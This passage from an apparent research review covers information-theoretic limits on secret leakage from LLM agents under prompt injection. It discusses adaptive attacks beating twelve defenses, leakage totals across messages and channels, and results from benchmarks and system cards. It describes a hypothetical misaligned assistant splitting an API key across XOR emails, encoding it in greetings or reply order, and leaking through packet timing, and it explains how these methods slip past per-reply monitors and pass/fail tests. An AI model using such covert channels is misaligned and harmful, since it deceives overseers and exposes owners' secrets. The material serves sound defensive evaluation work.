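For a secret with many possible values, the attacker must first narrow down the candidates and then confirm the best one. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) gives an upper limit on the expected number of queries, with one term for each step. The first term is the secret's entropy divided by the information per query, and the second is the logarithm of the desired accuracy divided by a KL divergence. For an API key, the first term dominates. Reducing the error from 1 percent to 0.01 percent raises the Fano limit only from 2,533 to 2,560 queries.

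Repetition helps the attacker only if the noise is drawn anew each time. If the assistant decides once, at random, whether to reply to this sender and then sticks to that decision, the attacker learns nothing more by emailing again.

### Bits about success are not bits of the secret

The target in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments was a success flag, which records whether an attack worked, so the experiments did not measure how many bits of a hidden prompt each reply gave away. For hidden prompts and forgotten articles, success meant recovering text that closely matched the original. For jailbreaks, it meant that a safety classifier flagged the response as harmful.

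A yes/no flag has at most 1 bit of entropy, so no reply can score higher, even one that contains the entire system prompt. Suppose one attempt in a hundred extracts the whole prompt, and every reply shows plainly whether it did. The average reply then carries 0.08 bits about the flag. An evaluator who put 0.08 into the Fano limit for a 128-bit key would conclude that the attacker needs about 1,600 queries, even though a single query could reveal the whole key.

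The theorem also assumes a fixed target that the replies gradually reveal. The flag doesn't fit this assumption because the outcome of an attempt can change from one query to the next. The researchers estimated the leakage, I, by taking the largest of three learned estimates, each designed as a lower bound, so their figure may be too low. That would make the required number of queries look too high and lead a defender to overestimate how safe the system is.

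### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

For defenses without a proved limit, the evidence comes from attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used automated searches that learned from each response, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. An attack succeeded if it reached the goal set by its test, which was often not data theft.

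| How the defense works | Defenses tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% | No limit existed |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% | No limit existed |
| Filters inputs or outputs with another model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%; 71% for PIGuard | No limit existed |
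| Relies on a hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 95% for MELON | An assumption |

None of the twelve defenses had a proved limit on leakage, so the attacks didn't break one. The original figures may have been accurate measurements. For example, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Fides, succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 percent of the time. The mistake was to assume that figure also applied to attackers who know the defense.

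Nasr and colleagues' results for MELON show the effect of each kind of adaptation. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and flags an injection if the agent makes the same tool calls again. An automated search that learned only from responses succeeded 76 percent of the time. The rate rose to 95 percent when the attacker also knew how MELON worked, because the attacker could then write an injection that behaved differently in the two runs. MELON's design implicitly assumed that the attacker wouldn't know about the substitute task.

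Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. This defense works only if text that can redirect the main model also disrupts the check. The attack redirected the main model without disrupting the check, so the defense failed even though the key stayed secret.

Human attackers still did better than the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defense works. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates would probably differ on current ones. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using these figures to rank the defenses, because the tests differed.

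Repeated attempts can matter as much as a clever attack. In adaptive tests of coding agents, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred.

### Defenses enforced outside the model

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues make that comparison in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026). They point out that researchers had mostly used fixed sets of attacks to test defenses such as Fides and CaMeL, which check an agent's actions with ordinary code. Testing against fixed attacks had also made the twelve defenses look strong.

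Narisetty and colleagues tested only one such defense, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. The checks are deterministic, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. The adaptive attack tried to persuade that model to permit a harmful action. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, working on part of AgentDojo. The figures are averages over three runs:

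| Tasks | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up against the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried a single attack template and didn't test any attack that used only permitted actions. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under standard attack from 45 to 27 percent. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of enforcement, though they state these limits plainly.

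Progent had no proven limit in bits that the attack could break. Its security depended on the rule-writing model resisting persuasion, which it did in this test. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels. These leaks show that an assumption about what the attacker can observe failed, but they don't invalidate CaMeL's proof because its guarantee doesn't cover them.

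If the agent may be misaligned, the defense needs a harsher test in which the model itself helps the attacker. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) covers both adaptive attackers and a compromised model. An upper limit on leakage calculated by counting possible outputs already assumes a compromised model.

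## How do bounds change when channels and turns are combined?

Caps obtained by counting possible outputs can be added across channels and turns to bound the total leak, even if one misaligned agent coordinates everything. Adding leaks measured separately for each message can underestimate the total, because two messages that each leak zero bits on their own can together reveal a whole API key. To get a valid total from per-message measurements, an evaluator has to bound how much each message reveals to an attacker who has kept all the earlier ones.

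### Two messages that leak nothing on their own

Suppose a misaligned assistant draws a random 128-bit string K and emails the attacker the exclusive or (XOR) of K and the API key, which has a 0 wherever the two agree and a 1 wherever they differ. It then sends K in a second email.

Suppose an AI system sends two emails that together encode an API key. Each email alone is a random string, because every value is equally likely whatever the key is. An evaluator who examines either one alone will correctly find zero leakage, by the Shannon or the min-entropy measure and for any distribution of the key. But an attacker with both emails can recover the key by flipping the bits of the second wherever the first has a 1. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) uses a one-bit version of this trick to show that the combined leakage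 is not, in general, the sum of the separate leakages.

The correct total comes from the chain rule for mutual information:

$$I(S;O_1,\dots,O_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(S;O_t \mid O_1,\dots,O_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the number of bits one message leaks to an attacker who already has all the earlier ones. For the two emails, the terms are 0 and 128 bits, whichever email goes first.

A monitor such as NIMBUS, which adds up a score for each reply, would compute a total of zero here if its critic received only the current reply. Splitting the key across more emails makes the leak even harder to notice. If nine emails each contain a random string and a tenth combines all nine strings with the key, any nine of the ten emails reveal nothing about the key.

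For two messages, the chain rule also gives the exact error from adding separate leakages:

$$I(S;O_1,O_2) = I(S;O_1) + I(S;O_2) + I(O_1;O_2\mid S) - I(O_1;O_2).$$

The last term corrects for repetition. If two replies both contain the reset code, each leaks 19.9 bits, but together they leak 19.9 bits, not 39.8. The third term measures coordination, meaning any dependence between the messages that remains once the secret is known. It is 128 bits for the XOR emails, because anyone who knows the key can compute one email from the other.

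Without coordination, the third term is zero, so the sum of the separate leakages is a safe upper limit. Two programs meet this condition if they share no memory or randomness and can't see each other's outputs, but a single agent writing both emails does not.

### Counting outcomes across channels

If one channel has N₁ possible outcomes and another has N₂, an attacker can see at most N₁ × N₂ combinations. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the channels' caps in bits add up. Coordinating the channels doesn't break this limit, because the agent can still pick only one combination. For example, the two XOR emails can each take 2¹²⁸ values, so their combined cap is 256 bits. They leak 128 bits, which is within the cap.

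Suppose the attacker writes to the email assistant from eight addresses. The owner lets the assistant send each address at most one reply, chosen from four approved texts, within a sixteen-minute window.

| What the attacker can see | Most possible outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which addresses get a reply | 2⁸ | 8 |
| Which text each reply uses | 4⁸ | 16 |
| The order of the replies | 8! = 40,320 | 15.3 |
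| The minute in which each reply leaves | 16⁸ | 32 |
| Sum | | 71.3 |

The first row covers the choice of recipient, the number of replies and complete silence, so the evaluator shouldn't count those again. If every reply went to the same address, only the number of replies, from zero to eight, would be visible, and that could leak at most 3.2 bits.

The sum is a valid cap, but it is higher than necessary because a reply that the assistant never sends has no text, and the sending times mostly determine the order. Counting each complete outcome once gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, or 50.3 bits, which is still far more than the 19.9 bits in the reset code.

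The owner can lower the cap by limiting the assistant's choices. If ordinary software holds the replies and releases them together in alphabetical order of address, each address has only five possible outcomes, which are the four texts and no reply. The cap falls to log₂ 5⁸, or 18.6 bits, which would still let an attacker guess the reset code 39 percent of the time. If everyone must get a reply, the cap falls to 16 bits and the attacker's chance of guessing the code to 6.6 percent.

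Fixing the wording of messages doesn't limit leakage much if the assistant controls the order in which it sends them. The order of N messages to different addresses can carry log₂ N! bits, so eight identical replies can carry 15.3 bits and 35 can carry the whole API key.

### When separate capacities add

Counting outcomes ignores noise, so it can greatly overstate what an unreliable channel leaks. The min-entropy capacity takes noise into account. For two channels that carry the same secret, a result first proved by Espinoza and Smith (2013), in *Min-entropy as a resource*, limits the combined min-entropy capacity to the sum of the separate ones. It requires the outputs to be independent once the secret is fixed:

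$$P(o_1,o_2\mid s) = P(o_1\mid s)\,P(o_2\mid s).$$

If each channel carries a different secret, and the channels don't influence each other, their capacities add exactly.

When two channels leak the same secret, the sum of their capacities can overstate the capacity of the pair. Suppose two independent signals each report a yes/no fact correctly 90 percent of the time. Each has a capacity of 0.85 bits, for a sum of 1.7, but Kawamoto and colleagues show that the pair's capacity is still 0.85 bits. When the signals disagree, an attacker can only guess at random, which cancels the accuracy gained when they agree.

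The addition rule for capacities doesn't carry over to min-entropy leakage for a given distribution of the secret, even when the channels are independent. Suppose an attacker gets the same kind of 90 percent reliable signal about three o'clock for the owner who is busy in one working hour out of ten. One "busy" signal makes busy and free equally likely, so always guessing "free" is still as good as any other strategy, and the leakage is zero. But two independent "busy" signals make the owner nine times as likely to be busy as free. With two signals, the attacker's overall chance of guessing right rises from 0.9 to 0.972, so they leak 0.11 bits together even though each leaks nothing alone.

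Kawamoto and colleagues prove an upper bound for this situation by adding a correction to the sum, equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the secret's most and least likely values. Here the correction is log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, which makes the bound useless for a yes/no fact, since such a fact holds at most 1 bit. They get better bounds by leaving out very unlikely values and adding a small allowance for the error. In one example with three possible secrets and ten uses of a noisy channel, the true leakage was 0.13 bits. Their improved bound was 0.74 bits, while adding capacities gave 4.1 bits.

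None of these results covers an agent that coordinates its channels. The XOR emails each have a min-entropy capacity of zero if considered alone. To cover coordination, the evaluator needs the second channel's capacity after every possible first message:

$$\sum_{o_1,o_2}\max_s P(o_1,o_2\mid s) \;\le\; \sum_{o_1}\max_s P(o_1\mid s)\,\sum_{o_2}\max_s P(o_2\mid s,o_1).$$

If the first channel has a capacity of C₁ bits and the inner sum never exceeds 2^C₂, the total is at most C₁ + C₂ bits. Once the attacker has the first XOR email, the second has a capacity of 128 bits, so the bound includes the leak. This bound is the counterpart of the chain rule for an attacker who gets one guess.

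For channels in series, the data-processing inequality holds for Shannon leakage, and *Foundations of quantitative information flow* (Espinoza Becerra, 2014) proves that it also holds for min-entropy leakage and the whole g-leakage family. Passing the assistant's reply through a rewriting model therefore can't increase the leak, as long as the rewriting model hasn't read the inbox itself.

### Many turns and one budget

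Even a tight daily cap allows a long secret to leak eventually. With replies released in a fixed order, the assistant can leak at most 18.6 bits a day, but at that rate it can leak the API key in seven days.

In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) apply the chain rule to conversations with a company assistant. If no answer leaks more than ℓ bits given all the earlier answers, an attacker needs at least H(S)/ℓ turns to remove all uncertainty about the secret.

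In their example, the secret is a nine-digit project code, which has 29.9 bits of entropy. The assistant refuses to state the code but can be led to reveal whether the first digit is 5 or higher. Halving the range with each question, as in the earlier search for the reset code, takes 30 questions. Working digit by digit takes up to 36, because each digit can need four questions. An attacker can also disguise the answers, for example by asking for a joke if a password contains the letter A and a weather report if it doesn't.

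Balashov and colleagues also report a simulation in which an attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90 percent accuracy over 20 turns. But their graph of leakage over successive queries is only an illustration, so evaluators cannot take a measured rate for ℓ from it.

A budget for a whole conversation must also account for the fact that how much a step leaks can depend on earlier answers. Suppose the first answer leaks 1 bit, and the attacker asks a second question, whose answer leaks 18 bits, only if the first answer is "yes". If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, a conversation leaks 10 bits on average. This would meet a 10-bit budget on the average, although half of all conversations leak 19 bits.

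Rogers and colleagues addressed this problem for differential privacy in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). Earlier theorems let an analyst choose each step based on previous results, but required a limit on every step's privacy loss to be fixed in advance. A *privacy filter* removes that restriction, starting with a total budget and blocking any step that would exceed what is left. A *privacy odometer* has no preset budget and gives an upper bound on the privacy loss so far.

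For worst-case limits, the proof that a filter works takes one line. Let Q be the probability of an output under a public reference that doesn't use the secret. Before each output, the software sets a cost εₜ, which may depend on everything that has already happened, and ensures that the secret makes no output more than e^εₜ times as likely. For the whole conversation,

$$\prod_t \frac{P(o_t\mid s,o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})}{Q(o_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})} \;\le\; e^{\sum_t \varepsilon_t} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}.$$

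The filter enforces the last inequality in every possible conversation, not just on average. ADLER's ledger applies the same principle within one answer by setting each token's charge before the client draws that token.

Simple addition gives a looser bound than necessary when there are many small steps. A hundred steps with ε = 0.1 add up to 10, but advanced composition lowers the total to about 6.3 if we accept a δ of one in a million. *DDUO* (2021) explains that choosing each step's ε along the way doesn't worsen the bound under simple addition, while the original filters for advanced composition had slightly worse constants. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later constructed filters that essentially match advanced composition. Rogers and colleagues proved that odometers must have a slightly looser bound.

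All channels that can carry the secret must share one budget, because separate budgets of 4 bits for emails, web requests and file names allow 12 bits in total. Under a shared 20-bit budget, the assistant could send one day's batch of replies, but after that its outputs could hardly vary in ways the attacker could detect. The owner can start a new budget by replacing the API key with a fresh random one, since bits of the old key reveal nothing about the new one.

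### Drafts that never reach the answer

An attacker who runs part of the system may see more than the user does. Yuan and colleagues found a leak of this kind in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model keeps those it accepts and replaces the first one it rejects. In the version they tested, the small model runs on the user's device and reads a private document, while the large model runs in the cloud without access to the document.

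Suppose the user asks whether they can afford a transfer. The small model drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". The cloud model can't check the balance, so it rejects the draft, and the final answer becomes "It depends on your balance". The final answer contains nothing private, but the cloud model has already received the balance in the draft.

In the planted-secret tests, 48 questions asked for a six-digit code. No answer from this design contained the code, but in 5 of the 48 sessions, rejected drafts carried all six digits to the cloud. The true leak was probably larger, because the count leaves out partial codes. By the chain rule, the total leakage is what the answer reveals plus what the drafts reveal to someone who already has the answer. An audit of the answers measures only the first part. Yuan and colleagues prove that this part can be zero while the drafts reveal the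 entire document.

If the cloud writes the drafts, they can't depend on the document, but the client's decision to accept or replace each draft token still does. In the earlier transfer example, the bank statement raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.2 to 0.67, which leaks 0.51 nats if the cloud's operator sees only the final word.

But the operator also has the draft. If the draft was "It depends" and the answer is "Yes", the operator can tell that the client replaced the draft because of the document. A client that ignored the document would never replace a draft, so this combination of draft and answer has probability zero under the reference. The KL divergence for the two together is therefore infinite, and the word-by-word charges no longer limit the total.

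A much weaker guarantee still holds. The private document can change the probability of any observation by at most the chance that the client replaces a draft. In this example, that is 47 percentage points for one word, and after three such words the guarantee no longer limits the change. ADLER avoids the problem because the client draws every token with randomness that the cloud doesn't have.

### Splitting a secret across web requests

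Prompt injections can also leak data without leaving a trace in the agent's answer. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B to summarize a web page that contained hidden instructions. The agent had a secret in its context, and the instructions told it to send the secret to the attacker in a web request, either whole or in four pieces. Lan and colleagues also varied where they hid the instructions and whether the page loaded directly or through redirects, and ran each of 16 combinations 30 times.

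The agent sent at least one request to the attacker in 423 of the 480 runs. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the final text looked harmless. In 120 control runs without an injection, the agent never contacted the attacker.

Splitting the secret reduced the share of runs with private data in the first request by 73 percent. Part of this drop came from attacks that failed altogether, as these counts from the paper's detailed results show:

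| | Secret sent whole | Secret split |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs | 240 | 240 |
| Runs with any request to the attacker | 238 | 185 |
| Runs with private data in the first request | 232 | 63 |
| Share of runs with a request that had private data in the first one | 97% | 34% |

The share of runs that reached the attacker fell by 22 percent. Among the runs that did, the share with private data in the first request fell by 65 percent. Together, these reductions cut the share of all runs that reached the attacker with private data in the first request by 73 percent. Failed attacks account for between 11 and 31 percent of that drop, depending on which reduction is applied first.

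Even the 65 percent may not come from successful splitting. By the paper's definition, a first request containing any fragment of the secret counts as a leak, so an attack that sends the pieces correctly should score 100 percent. The low figure suggests that the agent often garbled the pieces or that the test failed to recognize them. The paper also reports a lower leak rate for the first three requests (16 percent) than for the first one alone (26 percent), which is impossible under its definition because a leak in the first request is also a leak in the first three.

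Leakage per request can fall without reducing the total amount leaked. If an agent sends a 128-bit API key in four 32-bit pieces, a cap of 40 bits per request lets every piece through. A cumulative cap of 40 bits would block the second piece.

*Silent Egress* tested defenses only against attacks that sent the secret in one piece. With warnings in the prompt, 57 percent of attacks still got through, while a list of permitted domains stopped them all. A filter for random-looking values also stopped every attack, but it checked only values longer than ten characters. It would have ignored the four-character pieces used in the split attack.

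### Packet sizes and timing

Someone who can't read a message may still learn about its contents from its size and timing. Chat services usually send a reply in encrypted packets of a few tokens each. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each packet depends on the length of the text inside.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an internet provider could identify what a user is asking about from packet sizes and the gaps between packets. They sent 28 deployed models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. The score combines how many of these conversations a classifier finds with how many of the conversations it flags are correct. Guessing scores about 50 percent, and a perfect classifier scores 100. For 17 of the 28 models,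 the best classifier scored above 97 percent (the paper's text gives 98, but its table supports the lower figure).

Combining size and timing helped with some models much more than others. These are the results for one type of classifier:

| Model | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 76.8% | 78.7% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Large | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.6% |

An evaluator who tested either signal alone on Claude 3 Haiku would have underestimated the leak. With Mistral Large, packet sizes alone revealed nearly everything this classifier could detect.

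McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find at least 5 percent of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile. The paper's figures are consistent with a test that used about 2,300 unrelated conversations. In a test of that size, one false alarm would cut the share of alarms that were correct from 100 percent to 2.3 percent for an observer who finds a tenth of the money-laundering conversations.

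Average leakage in bits would understate the danger here. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, whether a given conversation is about it has an entropy of only 0.0015 bits. The Shannon leakage can't exceed that, even if the observer identifies every such user with certainty.

The defenses that McDonald and Bar Or tried helped only partly. On versions of GPT-4o mini, adding random text to vary the packet sizes lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, and inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent. Grouping tokens worked much better on most other models they tried. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their replies.

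These classifiers looked for an accidental leak. A misaligned agent could deliberately vary the length and pace of its replies, so we can infer little about how much the agent could send from a classifier trained on ordinary traffic. To cap this channel by counting, the service would have to make all packets the same size, send them at a fixed rate, and round the length of each reply up to one of a few values. With eight permitted lengths, an observer who sees only the encrypted traffic could learn at most 3 bits per reply, plus whatever the starting time reveals. These changes would slow replies and increase the amount of data sent.

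## What does a bit count tell that a pass/fail red-team test does not?

A proven limit in bits covers partial leaks and attacks that nobody has tried yet. A pass/fail test measures how often a particular set of attacks reached a goal the evaluator chose in advance. Evaluators need both because a leakage limit does not prevent attacks that leak nothing, such as a stranger ordering an agent to delete its owner's inbox.

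### How a pass/fail test works

To test the email assistant, an evaluator puts an invented reset code in its inbox, sends it emails containing injections, and searches its replies for the code. An attack succeeds if the code turns up. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how agent benchmarks came to score the user's task and the attacker's goal separately. AgentDojo, from 2024, has 629 security test cases and also records whether the agent completes its ordinary work, so a defense can't score well just by blocking everything. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, distinguishes attacks that reach their goal from those that only get partway. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), up to 86 percent of WASP's attacks got at least partway. WASP's creators called much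 of the remaining protection "security by incompetence", because the agents often couldn't carry out the attack.

Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, tested specifically whether attackers could steal secrets. They gave ten agents access to email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage, hid a secret string in one of these tools, and told the agents to keep it confidential. They planted the attacker's instructions in the same tool or another one. Each agent faced 100 attempts in each of 20 tool arrangements, spread over 14 kinds of attack, such as instructions in another language. They counted a leak only if the whole string appeared in a message the attacker could see.

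All ten agents leaked the secret. Simply asking for it worked 1 to 7 percent of the time with most models and 39 percent with Llama 3.1 70B, and the attacks multiplied these rates by 1.3 to 8. Defenses cut the success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but Llama 3.1 70B still leaked in 24 percent of attempts. These models are old, so the rates probably don't carry over to current ones.

Evertz and colleagues excluded attempts in which a tool call failed, about a tenth of the total. Counting them would have made an agent that was bad at using its tools look more secure. Even so, they suspect that trouble using the tools is part of why the smallest models leaked less.

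### One attempt or two hundred

AI companies now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a benchmark of 28 scenarios, built with the security company Gray Swan and others. Against Opus 5, a single attack succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but it also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

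Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, using an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each. Only 0.56 percent of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The low average is little reassurance to an operator whose deployment resembles one of those 13.

If every attempt had the same independent 0.56 percent chance, the attacker would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios. The successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios, so an evaluator can't calculate the risk over many attempts from the rate for one. The same is true of the older Claude Opus 4.5. At its single-attempt rate, at least one of a hundred independent attempts would have succeeded 99 percent of the time, but The Decoder reported 63 percent.

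The attack success rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time.

### Converting a success rate into bits

Suppose a defense fails with probability p and then reveals an n-bit secret whole. The rest of the time it reveals nothing, and the attacker can tell which has happened. All values of the secret are equally likely. A failure removes all n bits of uncertainty and a success for the defense removes none, so the Shannon leakage is

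$$I(S;O) = p\,n.$$

For the min-entropy leakage, we need the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. The attacker is certain to be right if the defense fails and otherwise has to guess blindly, which gives p + (1 − p)2⁻ⁿ. Dividing by the original chance of 2⁻ⁿ and taking the logarithm gives

$$L_\infty = \log_2\!\left(p\,2^n + 1 - p\right) \approx n - \log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

The approximation works whenever p is much larger than the chance that a blind guess is correct. For the 128-bit API key and a failure rate of 1 percent, the Shannon leakage is 1.28 bits and the min-entropy leakage is about 121 bits.

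A different defense might always reveal 1.28 bits by narrowing the key to 41 percent of the possible values. Its Shannon leakage is the same, but the attacker's chance of guessing the key rises only from 3 × 10⁻³⁹ to 7 × 10⁻³⁹. Smith's two programs differ in the same way.

| Failure rate | Reset code: Shannon | Reset code: min-entropy | API key: Shannon | API key: min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
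| 10% | 2.0 bits | 16.6 bits | 12.8 bits | 124.7 bits |
| 1% | 0.20 bits | 13.3 bits | 1.28 bits | 121.4 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.02 bits | 10.0 bits | 0.13 bits | 118.0 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.002 bits | 6.7 bits | 0.013 bits | 114.7 bits |

For all-or-nothing failures like these, the success rate is almost exactly the attacker's chance of getting the secret. The min-entropy figure adds only the size of the secret, and "one attempt in a hundred" is much easier to understand than "121 bits". An evaluator who knows that a defense fails only in this way should report only the success rate.

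Converting a bit limit into a success rate is more useful than the reverse. If a defense has a min-entropy capacity of C bits, no attacker can recover an n-bit secret with a probability above 2^(C−n). For the API key, a 10-bit cap limits the attacker's success rate to far below what any feasible number of test attempts could establish.

A published success rate can be converted to bits only if success means stealing a particular secret. Evertz and colleagues ran one such test on models without tools, with random four-digit codes as the secrets. Llama 3.1 70B revealed the code in 22.4 percent of attempts, which comes to 3.0 bits of Shannon leakage and 11.1 bits of min-entropy leakage, out of a possible 13.3. That rate is an average over 14 attacks, so an attacker who knew which one worked best would succeed more often.

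Most of the rates in the system cards can't be converted to bit counts. The published rate for the 28-scenario benchmark combines data theft with data destruction, system compromise and unwanted payments.

### A leak that passes the test

Suppose a misaligned assistant is leaking an API key of 32 hexadecimal digits to an accomplice. It begins each reply with one of sixteen greetings, and the accomplice knows which digit each greeting stands for. After 32 replies the accomplice has the whole key, although no reply contained any part of it as text. A test that searches the replies for the key would show an attack success rate of zero, however many conversations it covered.

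A count of possible outputs does include this leak, at 4 bits per reply, and the evaluator doesn't have to know what the greetings mean.

An agent can pass the test while leaking, even if it isn't misaligned. An agent that reveals the first three digits of a six-digit reset code in every conversation passes because it never reveals the whole code. But only a thousand candidates remain, so an attacker with three tries at the login page has a 0.3 percent chance of getting in, up from 0.0003 percent.

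The evaluator can write a stricter success rule that counts fragments, decodes common encodings and searches the whole conversation. This would catch the three digits, but it would catch the greetings only if the evaluator had thought of that code. WASP's partial scores don't solve the problem either, because they measure how far the attack progressed rather than how much of the secret got out. Evertz and colleagues call their test a conservative lower bound, reasoning that an agent that can't protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect anything more complicated.

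### What zero successes prove

If a defense fails with probability p in each of N independent attempts, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a perfect score of this kind. The study tested six setups, ranging from no defense to several defenses combined, on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The attacks tried to make the model print a marker, reveal another customer's secret, or choose a forbidden tool. Each setup faced 48 attacks, and the combined defense stopped all of them.

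Zero successful attacks in 48 attempts gives a 95 percent upper limit of 6.1 percent on the failure rate. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, so it doesn't bound the success rate of an attacker who tries something new. Alpay and Alpay did not test adaptive attackers or disguised encodings.

Even 6.1 percent is too optimistic as a limit on stolen secrets, because only 16 of the 48 attacks tried to steal one. Zero successes in 16 attempts gives an upper limit of 17 percent, and the undefended models leaked in 3 of 16 attempts, or 19 percent. In another 16 runs, the injected instruction to print a marker failed even without a defense, so those runs are almost no evidence that the defense works. The two models also faced the same eight tasks of each kind, so the attempts weren't really independent.

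In the tests of Opus 5 in a web browser, no attack succeeded in any of 129 environments with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Each environment had ten attempts, so if all 1,290 were independent, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.23 percent. But without those safeguards, 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded, all in 11 environments with about four successes each, which suggests that attempts in the same environment are not independent. Counting each environment once is safer and gives an upper limit of 2.3 percent for environments of this kind.

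By the same formula, evaluators would need about three million failed attacks to show that a defense fails less than once in a million attempts. Each attack would need a fresh, independent scenario, which is much harder to produce than a repeated run.

### A model that complies less, or a closed channel

A defense can stop an attack by making the model less likely to obey, or by removing the secret before the model sees it. Alpay and Alpay record which of these happened. They call the channel closed if the forbidden text, such as another customer's secret or the name of a banned tool, is absent from the model's input. (In information theory, the channel also includes everything the model does with that input.)

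| Defense | Successful attacks, out of 48 | Secrets leaked, out of 16 | Channels closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 3 | 0% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 21 | 9 | 0% |
| Removing other customers' records | 16 | 0 | 33% |
| Removing forbidden tools | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Filtering suspicious lines | 2 | 2 | 54% |
| Combination | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The markers labeled untrusted text as data but left it in the input. With them, the models chose forbidden tools less often, in 11 of 16 attempts instead of 15, but leaked secrets more often. The numbers are small, so the increase in leaks could be partly chance. The overall success rate would not have shown that the two results went in opposite directions.

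An attack that tried to make the model print a marker failed in all 16 trials against the undefended models and all 16 against the combined defense. The undefended models received the malicious instruction but happened not to follow it, while the combined defense removed the marker before it reached the model. With a new model or better wording, the attack could succeed when there is no defense, but it still couldn't succeed against the combined defense because the model would have no marker to copy.

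Alpay and Alpay express the difference as a formula. If q is the probability that the forbidden text stays visible, the attack's chance of success is

$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}}.$$

An evaluator can find q by inspecting the model's inputs, without assuming anything about how the model behaves. The chance of success with an open channel, p_open, depends on the model and the attack. With a closed channel, the model would have to guess the secret, and each guess at a random 128-bit key has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being right.

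A model meets the noninterference requirement for a secret if nothing it receives depends on that secret. But the leak test searches only for the exact marker, so an email that describes the secret in other words could remain in the input. For this reason, Alpay and Alpay state that a zero on their test doesn't prove that the mutual information is zero.

Closing a channel is practical for the API key. Ordinary software can attach the key to each request to the online service, so the model never needs to see it. Closing a channel is harder for private data the assistant has to read to do its job, such as the owner's calendar. The evaluator then needs a limit on the outputs or has to rely on the model's behavior.

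### What pass/fail tests do better

Leakage limits don't cover harmful actions that reveal nothing. If an injection makes the assistant delete the inbox or pay a false invoice, the attacker may learn zero bits about the owner's data. A pass/fail test can check directly whether the email is gone or the money has moved, so it will still be needed however well leakage is measured.

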